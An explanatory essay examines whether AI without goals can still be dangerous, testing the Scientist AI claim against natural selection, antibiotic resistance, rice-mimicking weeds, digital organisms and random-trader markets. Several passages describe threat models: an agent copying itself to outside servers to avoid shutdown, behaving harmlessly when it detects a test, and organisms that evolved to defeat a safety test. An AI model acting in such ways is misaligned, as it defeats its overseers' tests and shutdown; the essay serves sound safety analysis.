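# Can danger arise without goals? Natural selection, markets and self-fulfilling predictions as tests of a claim about AI

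## What does it mean to say that dangerous AI needs goals?

AI safety researchers use "loss of control" to mean that AI systems act against people's interests and people can no longer correct the systems or switch them off. Most accounts of how this could happen start with an AI system that has a goal. Almost any goal is usually easier to achieve if the system stays switched on and gains more money and computing power. Researchers call these intermediate steps instrumental goals. A capable system that pursues them comes into conflict with anyone who wants to shut it down, even if it has no malice.

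If the danger comes from an AI's goals, one remedy is to build AI without them. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, and his group have made a detailed proposal of this kind, called Scientist AI, which they are now developing at an organisation named LawZero. Its core is a predictor, a system that only takes a question and returns a probability. Engineers would build as much knowledge into the predictor as they could, and it would be goal-free, meaning that its answers would not depend on the outcomes those answers would cause.

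But many processes reach definite results that nobody aimed at. Natural selection produced the eye, and a rumour that a bank will fail can make the bank fail. Could processes like these make AI without goals as dangerous as AI with goals? The answer depends on exactly what the claim about goals means.

### Three pillars of agency

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) divides agency into three "pillars": affordances, intelligence and goal-directedness. Each comes in degrees, and a system is agentic if it has all three.

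Affordances are the actions open to a system, and so the ways it can affect the world. In *The Scientist AI*, LawZero's non-technical account of the project, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues contrast a weighing scale, which can only display weights, with a language model that has internet access and can send emails and run code. Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and use it in reasoning. A system can have much intelligence and few affordances, or the reverse. A person with locked-in syndrome, awake but unable to move, may be very intelligent, yet *The Scientist AI* counts them as having no affordances.

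The argument depends mostly on goal-directedness. Bengio and colleagues define a goal-directed agent as one that "breaks an a priori symmetry" by preferring one outcome in its environment to another, other things being equal. The symmetry is the absence of any ranking. Nothing in the final position of a chess game makes a win for White better than a loss, but a chess engine prefers one to the other. Its programmers could reverse that preference by changing a sign in the code, and the engine would then play just as expertly to lose. Bengio and colleagues therefore describe a goal as an arbitrary choice between some end and its negation. They also think that an agent needs a lasting internal state, because something has to keep track of which one was chosen.

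Their contrasting example is a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, which learns by a rule called log likelihood. Suppose the program has to give a probability p that a scan shows a tumour. It scores log p if there is a tumour and log(1 − p) if there is none. If 30 per cent of scans with a certain appearance do show a tumour, the program's average score on those scans is

0.3 log p + 0.7 log(1 − p),

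which is highest at p = 0.3. The best answer is simply the true frequency, and the program has nothing left to choose. Now let the designers count the tumour cases double. The average becomes 0.6 log p + 0.7 log(1 − p), and the best answer moves to 0.6/1.3, or about 0.46. The evidence no longer settles the answer by itself, because somebody decided that one class matters more. On the authors' view this second classifier has a preference.

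The program's preference is rather weak. It favors an answer, and would favor it just as strongly if nobody read the scan reports, so it is hard to name an outcome in the world that it prefers. The chess engine fits the definition better.

Language models are the case that matters in practice. A model that has only learned to match the distribution of human text counts as goal-free on this definition, but companies usually train it further to follow instructions and please human raters, which typically gives it goals. Even without further training, a few lines of scaffold (ordinary program code around the model) can state a goal in the prompt, ask what a person with that goal would do next, and carry out the reply. The model and scaffold together can therefore have a goal that the model alone lacks, so anyone who offers an example of danger without goals has to check the scaffold as well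 as the model.

### How strong is the claim?

Bengio and colleagues' central claim, based on the three pillars, is that "an AI system requires all three of these properties to pose the dangers" described in the first half of their paper. Those dangers come from a misaligned system that protects itself by deceiving its operators or breaking into other computers, until people cannot regain control.

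The next sentence is more cautious. The authors write that removing any one pillar would be enough to mitigate "most categories of loss-of-control risk". If the dangers require all three properties, a system without goals poses none of them. Under the more cautious claim, some categories of risk may remain without goals, and the rest may only shrink. Fornasiere and colleagues keep to the cautious version, taking as a starting idea that removing a pillar "substantially reduces the associated risks".

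The strong version is also nearly true by definition. The dangers on the paper's list are those of rogue agents, and in the paper's usage an agent is something with goals, so a system without goals cannot be a rogue agent. This is correct but not very reassuring, because people fear what a rogue agent would do to them, and it remains an open question whether something without goals could do the same.

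Fornasiere and colleagues argue that dangerous AI needs goals because an intelligent system with vast affordances but no goals "has no reason to use those affordances in any particular direction". That is true, but a thing can tend to move in a direction without having a reason to, as water tends to flow to the sea. The argument works only if the effects of a goal-free system scatter rather than build up in one direction. Something outside the system could prevent this, such as users who keep some systems and drop others, or a public that changes its behaviour on hearing a forecast.

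### Three readings

The slogan that dangerous AI needs goals can therefore mean at least three things.

- Reading A: a single AI system needs goals in order to be dangerous in this way.
- Reading B: a world whose AI systems are all goal-free is free of this kind of danger.
- Reading C: nothing steers towards harm without a goal.

Reading C is the strongest claim. If nothing steers towards harm without a goal, then a world of goal-free AI is safe from everything except people who want the harm, which is the separate problem of misuse. That is reading B, and it implies reading A, that a single goal-free system in such a world is safe. Refuting A would therefore refute B and C too, but refuting C would not refute A or B. Critics who cite evolution as settling the question have usually refuted only C.

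A process is a counterexample to C if it steers towards harm and nothing involved in it aims at that harm. The process can come from biology or elsewhere, and it need not contain any AI.

In a counterexample to B, all the AI systems must be goal-free, and their interactions with one another and with people must lead to the kind of danger that people fear from agents. The people will have goals, but none of them can want the harmful result. The present mass extinction of species is roughly like this on the human side, and Bengio and colleagues themselves cite it as a catastrophe that humans are causing without intending to.

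A counterexample to A must be a single system that has no goals, runs without an agent in its scaffold, and causes the danger without a crowd of competitors or successors to do the steering for it. This is by far the hardest of these demands to meet.

The original claim is reading A. It is about "an AI system", and so is the mathematics that LawZero has built since. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a safety guarantee for one predictor and leaves to future work whether it holds when several predictors interact. The guarantee also excludes deliberate misuse and honest mistakes that do not form a coordinated pattern, so an example of either would not count against it.

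The 2025 paper does not assert reading C, and one of its passages is hard to reconcile with that reading. In it, Bengio and colleagues write that competition between companies and between countries is selecting for AI systems that are more agentic and therefore more dangerous. A company can contribute to that result while aiming only at a better product.

The guarantee does not extend to reading B. But the 2025 paper also advises researchers, developers and policymakers to favour non-agentic AI because it may deliver the benefits of innovation without the risks of the present course. Someone who takes this advice will want to know what happens once goal-free systems are everywhere, with rival firms selling them and millions of people acting on their answers, and reading A does not cover that situation. The paper acknowledges that a prediction can change the probability of the thing predicted,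 and that this is a concern even for a pure predictor. In a footnote, Fornasiere and colleagues add the influence of recommendation algorithms on public discourse, and the lesson from ecology that rapid changes to a connected environment can be catastrophic although each change looks minor.

### Steering without an aim

Testing any of these readings requires a definition of steering that doesn't assume a goal. An optimization process is any process that reliably moves a situation towards a narrow set of outcomes from many starting points, and keeps doing so when something disturbs it. This definition covers only the behaviour of the whole system, so it leaves open which part does the optimizing and whether any part has a goal. A closely related concept in the mathematics of dynamical systems is the attractor, a set of states that a system tends towards from a wide range of starting points.

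A marble dropped anywhere inside a mixing bowl ends up at the bottom. If someone flicks it while it rolls, it takes a different path to the same spot. Grains of rice thrown on a kitchen floor, by contrast, land differently with every throw.

Optimization of this sort comes in degrees. If a ruler is placed on edge across the bowl, the marble stops against it. A child who wants the marble at the bottom will lift it over the ruler. Both can bring about the same outcome, but the child can deal with far more kinds of interference, including kinds nobody anticipated.

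This definition covers a great many systems. *Defining optimization*, which discusses hard cases for definitions like this one, raises two difficulties. First, if we can call whatever a system did its target, then everything optimizes. Second, most definitions include any system with an attractor, however simple, even though optimization interests people because its results are in some way unusual or surprising. Both difficulties are manageable, and it helps to name the outcome before looking at where the system went and to ask how improbable that outcome was.

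### Goal-like danger

Goal-like danger is a harmful outcome that chance would rarely produce, that a process reaches from many starting points, and that the process still reaches when people put obstacles in the way.

If an AI agent copied itself to outside computers to avoid a shutdown, chance would not be a serious explanation, because random file operations would practically never leave a working copy of a large model on a rented server. An agent bent on survival would attempt the copy from whichever data centre it ran in, and if the operators closed one network route, it would look for another. A medical AI that recommends the wrong drug may kill a patient, but the error can be explained without steering, and a pharmacist who checks the prescription may well stop it. An asteroid strike is both improbable and terrible, but the asteroid would have missed if it had started a little to one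 side. Neither harm is less bad for failing the tests. But an adversary is so hard to guard against because it finds the routes that a precaution leaves open, and neither the drug error nor the asteroid does this.

Improbability alone would be a poor guide to whether a harm comes from a goal. Suppose a harmful plan goes through only if a safety checker wrongly approves all twenty of its steps, and the checker errs on one step in ten. If the errors are independent, the chance of all twenty is 0.1 to the power of 20, or one in a hundred billion billion. If such plans repeatedly go through, the errors cannot be independent and must have a common cause. That cause might be a goal, but it might also be a gap in the checker's training data that keeps it from recognizing one type of harm. In that case, a second checker trained on different data would probably catch the plan, and the harm would fail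 the test of obstacles.

That test is the most demanding of the three and the vaguest. The marble recovers from a flick but is stopped by the ruler, so we have to specify the obstacles when we judge whether a process passes. The relevant obstacles are those people would put up once they noticed the harm, such as a filter or an off switch.

LawZero's recent work contains a very similar idea. In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues observe that intention is difficult to establish directly but has a statistical signature: "reliably producing an outcome that unaimed behavior would reach only with vanishing probability". They compare reaching such an outcome to finding a needle in a haystack. Doing so reliably takes optimization, which needs some signal of how close it has come. They keep any such signal out of the predictor's training, a requirement they call consequence invariance. The signature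 covers improbability and reliability but not obstacles, although a process that reliably produces an outcome people resist must overcome some.

The signature is too broad to be a mark of intention, because natural selection bears it too. Chance would never have assembled an eye, yet separate lineages have evolved eyes from different starting points, and nobody intended any of them (unless we stretch the notion of agency to cover selection itself). The signature is evidence of optimization, whether or not there is a goal behind it. The haystack argument survives this correction, because it depends only on the absence of a signal. In evolution the signal is reproduction, since an animal that sees slightly better leaves, on average, slightly more offspring. But a signal that is absent from a predictor's training can still be present in the world in which people use the predictor.

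## How does natural selection steer outcomes without a goal?

Natural selection occurs in any population where members vary, offspring tend to inherit their parents' traits, and some traits lead their bearers to leave more offspring than others do. Those traits become more common, even if no member of the population knows which traits they are.

Suppose some rabbits in a warren have thicker fur than others, and a hard winter kills fewer of the thick-furred ones. The spring litters will then contain a larger share of thick-furred rabbits than last year's. If every rabbit had equally thick fur, the winter deaths could not change the mix. If fur thickness depended on diet and not on parents, the survivors' young would be no furrier than last year's. And if fur thickness made no difference to survival, the mix would change only by chance.

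Natural selection does not require living things. In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) collect stories from researchers who run evolution inside computers, where a genome is a data structure and reproduction means copying it in memory. They regard this as real evolution, not just a simulation of it, because the three conditions hold.

### How quickly an advantage spreads

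The replicator equation describes how the shares of competing types change over time:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ (fᵢ − f̄)

Here xᵢ is the share of the population made up of type i, and t is time. The fitness fᵢ is the rate at which each member of type i adds new members, and f̄ is the average fitness of the population, with each type weighted by its share. A type's share grows when its fitness is above average and shrinks when it is below. Fitness can depend on the shares themselves, as when a disguise works only while few animals have it.

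For a population that reproduces in separate generations, the matching equation is

xᵢ′ = xᵢ wᵢ / w̄

where xᵢ′ is the share of type i in the next generation, wᵢ is the average number of offspring that a member of type i leaves, and w̄ is the average over everyone. With two types, we can divide one equation by the other, and w̄ drops out:

x₁′/x₂′ = (w₁/w₂) × (x₁/x₂)

The ratio x₁/x₂ is the odds of meeting type 1 rather than type 2. If type 1 leaves 1 per cent more offspring, its odds grow by a factor of 1.01 in every generation. To go from 1 per cent of the population to 99 per cent, the odds must rise from 1/99 to 99, a factor of 9,801. The number of generations this takes is

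ln 9,801 / ln 1.01 = 9.190 / 0.00995 ≈ 924.

With a 10 per cent advantage it takes about 96 generations. The 924 generations would last about 23,000 years in people, at 25 years per generation, and about thirteen days in bacteria that divide every twenty minutes.

These equations leave out luck. A new variant starts as a single copy, and its bearer may die before reproducing, however good the variant is. Under a standard approximation in population genetics, a new variant's chance of becoming established is about twice its advantage, so a variant with a 1 per cent advantage disappears about 98 times in 100. But a large population produces the same mutation repeatedly, which makes the variant almost certain to become established eventually. If the mutation arises independently 200 times, the chance that every copy dies out is 0.98 to the power of 200, or about 2 per cent.

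### The Price equation

The replicator equation follows types. The American scientist George Price found a more general equation around 1970 that follows the average of any measurable trait, and Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, derives it from definitions alone:

ΔE(z) = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

The trait, such as antler length, is z. E is the average over all parents, so ΔE(z) is the change in the average trait from parents to offspring. Fitness w is now relative, meaning a parent's number of offspring divided by the population average. Cov(w, z) is the covariance of fitness and trait, which is positive if parents with more of the trait tend to leave more offspring. Gardner defines selection as this term. Δz is the difference in the trait between a parent's offspring and the parent, and E(w Δz) covers everything that happens in transmission, such as copying errors.

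Selection can accumulate small advantages only if copying is accurate enough to preserve them. Suppose half the population carries the variant with the 1 per cent advantage, and set z to 1 for carriers and 0 for the rest. The covariance term is then 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.01/1.005, or about 0.0025, so the carriers rise from 50 per cent to 50.25 per cent in one generation. (The replicator equation gives the same answer.) But if copying errors leave one in 200 of the carriers' offspring without the variant, the transmission term is about −0.0025, which cancels the gain.

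Gardner grants that the Price equation is an identity and predicts nothing by itself. Critics have compared it to a footballer explaining that his team will win by scoring more goals than the other side, and Gardner replies that a child learning the game needs exactly that explanation. In an unfamiliar case, we can use the equation to work out what to look for: a unit, living or not, that something keeps or copies; a trait that varies between units; and a covariance between the trait and the copying.

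It also makes plain what selection does without. Every quantity on the right-hand side describes the parents and the offspring they leave now. No term refers to a later state of the world, and none ranks one such state above another. The nearest thing to the reversible sign in a chess engine's code is the sign of the covariance, which depends on the surroundings. Thick fur goes with more offspring in a cold climate and with fewer in a hot one. (Some philosophers would still credit evolution with a goal in a thinner sense.)

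### Antibiotic resistance

An antibiotic is an obstacle that people deliberately put in bacteria's way. *Systematic review on genomic insights into antimicrobial resistance in ESKAPE pathogens*, which covers six kinds of bacteria notorious in hospitals, lists three main ways past it. Some bacteria make an enzyme that breaks up the drug. Others have an altered version of the molecule that the drug attacks. Others keep the drug from building up inside the cell by letting less of it in or pumping it out. Bacteria get these abilities through mutation and from mobile genetic elements, which are pieces of DNA that can pass from one species to another. *Proteomic Insights into Bacterial Responses to Antibiotics* describes mobile genetic elements as the more important source.

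Suppose one bacterium in a million is resistant to a drug, and a course of treatment kills 99.9 per cent of the susceptible bacteria and none of the resistant ones. About one in a thousand of the survivors is then resistant. If the infection grows back and the patient takes the same drug again, resistant and susceptible bacteria become about equally common. A weaker drug that killed only 99 per cent of susceptible bacteria would take three courses to produce the same result. So unless the treatment clears the infection completely, a drug that is better at killing susceptible bacteria makes resistance spread faster.

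The most comprehensive recent estimate of the toll comes from *Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance 1990–2021* (Naghavi, Vollset and colleagues, 2024). The paper combines 520 million hospital, laboratory, mortality and other records, and uses statistical models to fill the gaps for 204 countries and territories. It estimates that 1.14 million fewer people would have died in 2021 (uncertainty range 1.00 to 1.28 million) if every resistant infection had instead been one the drugs could treat, and 4.71 million fewer if those infections had not occurred at all. The smaller figure is the better measure of the effect of resistance itself, and the paper forecasts that it will be 1.91 million in 2050.

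Doctors keep carbapenems as a last resort, so these antibiotics put selection pressure on bacteria that have already survived other drugs. Among Gram-negative bacteria, one of the two broad classes, resistance to carbapenems increased more than resistance to any other group of drugs. Naghavi and colleagues estimate that deaths caused by this resistance rose from 127,000 in 1990 to 216,000 in 2021.

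But deaths from resistant infections among children under five fell by more than half between 1990 and 2021, while deaths among people over seventy rose by more than 80 per cent. *Antimicrobial Resistance in Pediatric Infections* attributes the improvement among children largely to vaccination, infection prevention and better access to care. The Price equation may explain why some of these measures kept working. A drug makes resistance covary strongly with bacterial survival. Clean water, by contrast, keeps both resistant and susceptible bacteria out of children, so it reduces infections without giving resistance any advantage.

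### Weeds that look like rice

Rice farmers in China have fought barnyard grass for a very long time. The common form sprawls, with loose leaves and red or purple stem bases. Another form, found in rice paddies, grows upright and compact with green stem bases, and its seedlings are hard to tell from rice.

Longjiang Fan, a crop scientist at Zhejiang University, and his colleagues studied how this form arose. According to their account, *Adaptation to agricultural environments via crop mimicry*, they grew more than 800 samples of the weed from across China in an experimental paddy in 2017 and recorded their shapes. They repeated the trial with about 250 samples in 2018. Zhejiang University's *Genomic sequencing on hardy weeds provides evidence on crop mimicry* (2019) reports that they then resequenced the genomes of 328 samples from the Yangtze River basin and sorted them into mimics, non-mimics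 and a mixed group. The mimics were less genetically diverse and had split from the non-mimics about a thousand years ago. The regions of the genome with signs of selection contained 87 genes that probably affect the plant's shape, including one that controls how far its shoots lean outwards.

The team's explanation is hand weeding. In *Hiding in plain sight*, from Washington University in St. Louis, Kenneth Olsen, a biologist who worked on the study, says that farmers easily spot and remove any weed that sticks out, and that over hundreds of generations this favoured the strains that did not. The farmers wanted fewer weeds, but by carefully removing the ones they noticed, they selected for weeds that were harder to spot.

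The genomes show that something selected for upright growth, but they do not show what it was. An upright plant might also get more light in a crowded paddy. The green stems are harder to explain that way, and the date fits selection by weeding, because rice farming on the Yangtze expanded rapidly under the Song dynasty, around a thousand years ago. In the United States, common barnyard grass is a major weed, but the mimic has never become widespread in the main rice-growing region. Olsen speculates, in line with the theory, that this is because American farmers rely on machines, which do not remove weeds by their looks.

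The process that shaped barnyard grass may also have produced oats and rye. The Soviet botanist Nikolai Vavilov proposed that both descend from weeds that came to resemble wheat, as Williams (2020) recounts in *Genomics Reveals How Humans Can Inadvertently Drive Plant Mimicry*. If Vavilov was right, farmers who wanted only wheat also produced two other crops.

### Digital organisms that played dead

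The case closest to the worries about AI is an experiment on digital organisms, which were small computer programs that copied themselves. Charles Ofria, a researcher in digital evolution at Michigan State University, was studying how well these organisms withstood harmful mutations when mutation rates were high. A program that performed certain tasks ran faster and therefore copied itself faster. For his study, Ofria tried to stop the population from evolving faster copying.

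According to Lehman and colleagues, he set the system to pause whenever a mutation occurred, measure how fast the mutant copied itself in an isolated test environment, and delete it if it was faster than its parent. This should have kept copying rates from ever rising. They stayed flat for a while, but then began to climb.

Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. The organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs, so the test recorded no improvement, but they still copied themselves quickly in the main population. He changed the test to draw its inputs from the same random distribution as the main environment. This helped, but copying rates still rose because organisms now performed the useful tasks only some of the time. An organism that did a task half the time had an even chance of passing the test.

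A test that gives each such mutant an even chance of deletion will probably miss some. If ten arise separately, the chance that it catches all ten is one in 1,024. The test ran only when a mutation occurred, so a lineage that had passed once could keep its advantage for as long as it copied itself unchanged. Ofria finally succeeded by tracking copying rates along each line of descent in the live population and deleting any organism that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors.

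Variants that halted on the test inputs survived, and the rest were deleted. These organisms had no model of Ofria and no plan that he was frustrating. From outside, though, the result looks like deception. AI safety researchers fear that a capable agent with something to hide would act the same way, behaving harmlessly when it detects a test and differently afterwards.

The story is an anecdote with almost no figures. Lehman and colleagues chose their 32 stories from 90 submissions for being surprising, so we cannot use the collection to estimate how often such things happen. It does show that they can happen, which is enough for a counterexample.

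### Applying the three tests

Goal-like danger has to be improbable by chance, reached from many starting points, and still reached when people put obstacles in the way.

Chance alone does not explain any of the three cases. A random mutation can make one bacterium resistant, but chance would not make resistance common in hospitals around the world. It also would not give a weed the posture, leaf shape and stem colour of the crop beside it.

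Drug resistance gives the best evidence that selection can reach the same outcome from different starting points, since bacteria of many species have become resistant to many classes of drug by quite different mechanisms. Not all of these species evolved resistance independently, because a mobile genetic element can carry one mechanism to several species. The evidence from weeds is one well-studied case and Vavilov's proposal about two others. Ofria's organisms evaded two versions of his test in different ways, but Lehman and colleagues do not say how often the experiment would end the same way if repeated.

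Each obstacle, whether the antibiotic, the weeding or the test environment, gave an advantage to the variants that could evade it. This happens when an obstacle removes some variants and spares others because of a heritable trait, but leaves the harm itself untouched. Farmers removed plants that looked like weeds, so they selected for weeds that looked like crops. Ofria's first test removed organisms that copied quickly in the test, so it selected for organisms that copied slowly during it. His last measure worked because it acted on how fast organisms copied outside the test.

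Selection therefore overcomes many obstacles but not others, like the marble that recovers from a flick but stops at the ruler. That is enough to refute reading C, the claim that nothing steers towards harm without a goal. Antibiotic resistance kills more than a million people a year, and neither the bacteria nor the doctors nor the farmers who give antibiotics to livestock are aiming at those deaths. This does not refute reading A, which concerns a single AI system, because in each case the steering took a population and many generations.

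### What selection cannot do

Natural selection can't plan ahead as an agent can by accepting a loss today for a gain next year. A variant that reduces reproduction now becomes rarer now, whatever it might have led to. Suppose two mutations together would give a bacterium a large advantage, but each alone is slightly harmful. Selection will keep removing bacteria with only one of the mutations before both can occur in the same bacterium.

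Doctors exploit this weakness when they treat tuberculosis with several drugs at once. Suppose there are a billion bacteria, and each of two resistance mutations occurs once in a billion divisions. A cell resistant to a given drug will appear about once per generation, but the other drug will kill it. A cell that acquires both mutations at once will appear only about once in a billion generations. Mobile elements that carry several resistance genes can make a cell resistant to several drugs in one step, which is one reason they are so troublesome. The same limit matters for AI because a scheming agent might behave well for years and then act once, whereas selection cannot adapt behavior to an event that happens only once.

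Selection can also drive the population it acts on to extinction, which biologists call evolutionary suicide. The replicator equation depends only on relative fitness, so a type can take over while the whole population shrinks. In a simple example, animals graze a common pasture, and a greedy variant always leaves 1 per cent more offspring than the restrained one. Greedy grazing wears out the pasture, so each restrained animal leaves 1.05 − 0.1x offspring, where x is the share of greedy animals. The ratio of greedy to restrained animals still rises by 1 per cent per generation, and after 924 generations greedy animals have gone from 1 per cent of the herd to 99 per cent. Once their share passes about 55 per cent, the population starts to shrink. When nearly every animal is greedy, numbers fall by about 4 per cent per generation, and at that rate a population of a million would die out in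 roughly 330 generations.

An agent that wanted to survive would stop before that point. Selection is therefore less like the rogue AI of the usual story, which protects itself, but it can still harm anyone who shares the pasture.

The third limit is speed, which researchers measure in bits. One bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely possibilities, so a round of selection that discards half the candidates supplies at most one bit. *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* gives the example of two parents with sixteen children, of whom only two survive to reproduce. Going from sixteen to two takes three halvings, or three bits. A species would die out if selection removed more individuals than breeding could replace, so the number of offspring limits how many bits selection can supply in each generation.

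How much information a genome can gain from selection depends on how the species reproduces. In 1999 the physicist David MacKay analysed a model in which a genome is a string of G sites, each either right or wrong, and fitness is the number of right ones. He found that the population gains at most about one bit per generation if mutation is the only source of variation, but can gain of the order of √G bits if parents also recombine their genomes, as in sexual reproduction. This contradicted an earlier result that allowed only a small fraction of a bit per generation, even with sex.

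MacKay's result follows from how much children differ. Without recombination, a child differs from its parent only by a few new mutations, most of them harmful. With recombination, each child gets a fresh mixture of its parents' sites. If G is 10,000 and about half the sites are right, the number of right sites varies across the population with a standard deviation of √(10,000/4), or 50. Keeping the fitter half then gains tens of right sites per generation instead of one. The model assumes that each site contributes separately to fitness, which is not true of real genes. *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* (Hledík, Barton and Tkačik, 2022) later proved a general bound on the information a population can accumulate per generation, allowing for finite population size and random mutation.

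Even at the faster rate, building an eye would take a long time. Drug resistance can spread in weeks because it needs so little information. Taking a variant from one in a million to nearly the whole population takes about twenty bits, and a drug that kills 999 in 1,000 susceptible bacteria supplies about ten bits per course.

### When the population is software

Most of these limits are weaker when selection acts on programs. A program can copy itself in seconds. If each generation took ten seconds, the variant with the 1 per cent advantage would go from 1 per cent to 99 per cent of the population in a little over two and a half hours. The copies are also exact, so no advantage is lost to copying errors, and the transmission term in the Price equation is zero unless somebody alters the program.

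An engineer with enough computing power can also generate a million variants of a program and keep only the best, which supplies about twenty bits of information in one round. No mammal can bear a million young and lose all but one. The engineer can also restore an old version of the program from a disk, whereas in the replicator equation a type whose share has fallen to zero stays at zero.

Selection itself still acts only on immediate results, but the people around the software can plan further ahead. A programmer can keep a version that does worse today because it may lead to a better one, or combine the best parts of two versions that could never have combined on their own. The foresight and any goal behind it are then the programmer's, so a resulting disaster would be a weaker example of danger without goals.

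Speed also helps the defenders. Ofria could rewrite his test and run it again, which no rice farmer of the Song dynasty could do. Selection can also be slow when copying is fast, because it has to wait until the variants have fared differently. If selection between two programs depends on whether customers renew a yearly contract, a program with a 1 per cent advantage takes 924 years to grow from a 1 per cent share to a 99 per cent share, however quickly the files copy, while one with a tenfold advantage takes four years.

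## Do markets steer outcomes that no trader aims at?

Customers determine which firms grow by renewing some contracts and dropping others, much as a hard winter determines which rabbits breed. But a market seems a poor example of steering without a goal, because the people in it have goals. The baker wants money and the customer wants bread, so it would be odd to say that no one's goal played a part in getting the bread to the customer.

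The usual reply is that nobody in the market aims at the overall result. A baker, for example, is not trying to send the city's flour to wherever people value it most. Some economists have built models in which the participants have almost no goals, to see how much of the usual result remains.

### Survival without profit-seeking

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, argued that firms survive if they make profits and disappear if they make losses, whatever their owners intended. His account does not rely on the textbook assumption that firms maximize profit. He objected that a firm unable to foresee the future has no way to maximize profit, because each action has a range of possible results and the ranges for different actions overlap.

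In his illustration, thousands of travellers leave Chicago on roads they picked at random, and only one road has petrol stations. Soon only the travellers on that road are still moving, and an onlooker might credit them with foresight. If the petrol stations move to a different road, the pattern of traffic changes too, although no traveller has changed route.

Alchian also imagines a survey in which every businessman says that he does not adjust his workforce when wages rise. Suppose half the firms in a trade use ten hours of labour and $20 of machinery to make a table, and the other half use four hours and $100 of machinery. At a wage of $10 an hour, the tables cost $120 and $140 to make. At $20 an hour, they cost $220 and $180. If tables sell for $200, the firms that use more labour go bankrupt, and the average labour in a table falls from seven hours to four. The trade as a whole has responded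 to the higher wage, even though every businessman answered the survey truthfully.

Alchian argued that motives and foresight, "while sufficient, are not necessary", without denying that real businesspeople have motives. He also recognised that selection favours the best of what firms have tried, which may be far from the best possible, and that a firm may last a century by luck alone. He cites a calculation by the mathematician Émile Borel, in which a million pairs of Parisians toss coins once a second, eight hours a day, and each pair stops when the players are level again. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing.

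Heredity is the theory's weak point. Alchian replaces it with imitation, in which firms copy whatever seems to have made others successful. The economist Sidney Winter later objected that firms can't know what to copy if the success was an accident. In the Price equation, profit may covary with a good practice while poor copying cancels the gain.

### Buyers who choose at random

Gary Becker applied similar reasoning to buyers in *Irrational Behavior and Economic Theory* (1962). Economists usually derive the law of demand, that people buy less of a thing when its price rises, by assuming that buyers get as much satisfaction as they can for their money. *Becker random behavior and the as-if defense of rational choice theory* describes Becker's model, in which consumers instead pick at random among the combinations of goods that use up their budget, each equally likely.

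Suppose each buyer has $100 and spends a random share s of it on coffee at price p, with every share from zero to one equally likely. Each buyer gets 100s/p cups. Since s averages one half, the average purchase is 50/p, which is 25 cups at $2 and 12.5 cups at $4. Peck (2006) shows that the shares need not be equally likely. Any distribution with the same average gives the same average demand, which is also the demand of a perfectly rational consumer who always spends the average share on coffee.

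If each buyer draws a new share after the price doubles, one in four will buy more coffee than before, even though the market as a whole buys less. Peck (2018) has students simulate such buyers in a spreadsheet, where they can see that, with enough buyers, the market's demand curve slopes down even though some individual curves do not. Average purchases also fall if buyers receive extra income to make up for the higher price. In the coffee example, suppose everything else costs $1 a unit. The old average purchase, 25 cups and 50 units of other things, costs $150 at the new price. Random buyers with $150 each would buy 18.75 cups on average, which is still fewer than 25.

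Demand falls when the price rises because the budget no longer covers some combinations of goods. Becker concluded that households may be irrational "and yet markets quite rational". Sundstrom (2014) accepts this if it means that demand slopes down, but warns against reading it as a claim that the goods end up with the right people.

Becker's account also leaves open where prices come from. His buyers take prices as given, as the economist Israel Kirzner pointed out in an exchange that Langlois (2009) recounts in *Irrational Behavior and Rational Addiction*. According to Econlib, Kirzner argued that a market can reach equilibrium only if at least some people in it act purposefully. For example, someone has to raise the price when there is too little coffee.

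### Traders with zero intelligence

Three decades later, Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder tested a market in which traders set the prices themselves, at random. Sunder (2022) recalls in *The Importance of Structural Rationality* that the discovery was largely an accident. He was teaching a course on program trading at Carnegie Mellon University, and his students, having written trading programs, asked him to enter one too, so he and Gode wrote one with a single line of code.

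The market was a double auction with six buyers and six sellers. Buyers called out bids, sellers called out asks, and a deal took place whenever a bid met or exceeded an ask. Each seller had a private cost for each unit, such as $34 for the first and $46 for the second, and earned the difference between price and cost. Each buyer had a private value for each unit and earned the difference between value and price. Supply and demand balanced at a price between $82 and $86. No trader knew this range, but when the students traded by hand, prices soon settled in the low eighties.

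Gode and Sunder called their trading programs zero-intelligence traders. As a seller, a program offered to sell at a random price between its cost and $200. As a buyer, it bid a random amount between zero and the good's value to it. The programs had no memory and did not learn or try to make a profit, but they could not make offers that would lose money. Gode and Sunder also ran a version without the ban on losses.

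They judged each market by its efficiency, which is the total gain from all the deals as a share of the largest gain possible. For example, suppose five buyers value a ticket at $10, $8, $6, $4 and $2, and giving up a ticket costs five sellers $1, $3, $5, $7 and $9. The total gain is largest when the three buyers with the highest values buy from the three sellers with the lowest costs, which yields $24 − $9 = $15. If all ten people trade, the total gain is only $30 − $25 = $5, an efficiency of 33 per cent. Moving three tickets from random sellers to random buyers would gain $3 on average, an efficiency of 20 per cent.

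Gode and Sunder published their results for five markets in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders* (1993). Human traders achieved about 90 to 100 per cent efficiency. The random traders who were barred from trading at a loss achieved 97 to nearly 100 per cent, and those who were not barred achieved about 49 to 90 per cent. According to Sunder, he and Gode were convinced that a software error had produced the result, and they spent months looking for it. They found many bugs, but none that changed the result.

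Without the ban, random traders do badly because they make deals that cost the seller more than the buyer gains, as in the ticket market when everyone trades. With the ban, the remaining danger is that a buyer who values the good less gets it ahead of one who values it more. Suppose one buyer values the only unit at $1 and bids at random between zero and $1. Many rivals value it at some lower amount v and bid between zero and v, so the highest rival bid is almost exactly v. A rival wins if the first buyer happens to bid less than v, which has probability v, and the loss is then 1 − v. The expected loss is

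v × (1 − v),

which is never more than a quarter. Rivals with a very low value would waste most of the possible gain but hardly ever win, while rivals with a high value often win but waste little. This gives an efficiency of at least 75 per cent however many rivals there are. Sunder reports that the bound rises to 81 per cent in a double auction, where a bad deal also requires a low enough ask from the seller.

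Traders also need several chances to agree. If an item costs the seller nothing and is worth $1 to the buyer, a random bid will be at least as high as a random ask only half the time. But if the two traders make new random offers for ten rounds, they will fail to reach a deal only once in 1,024 times.

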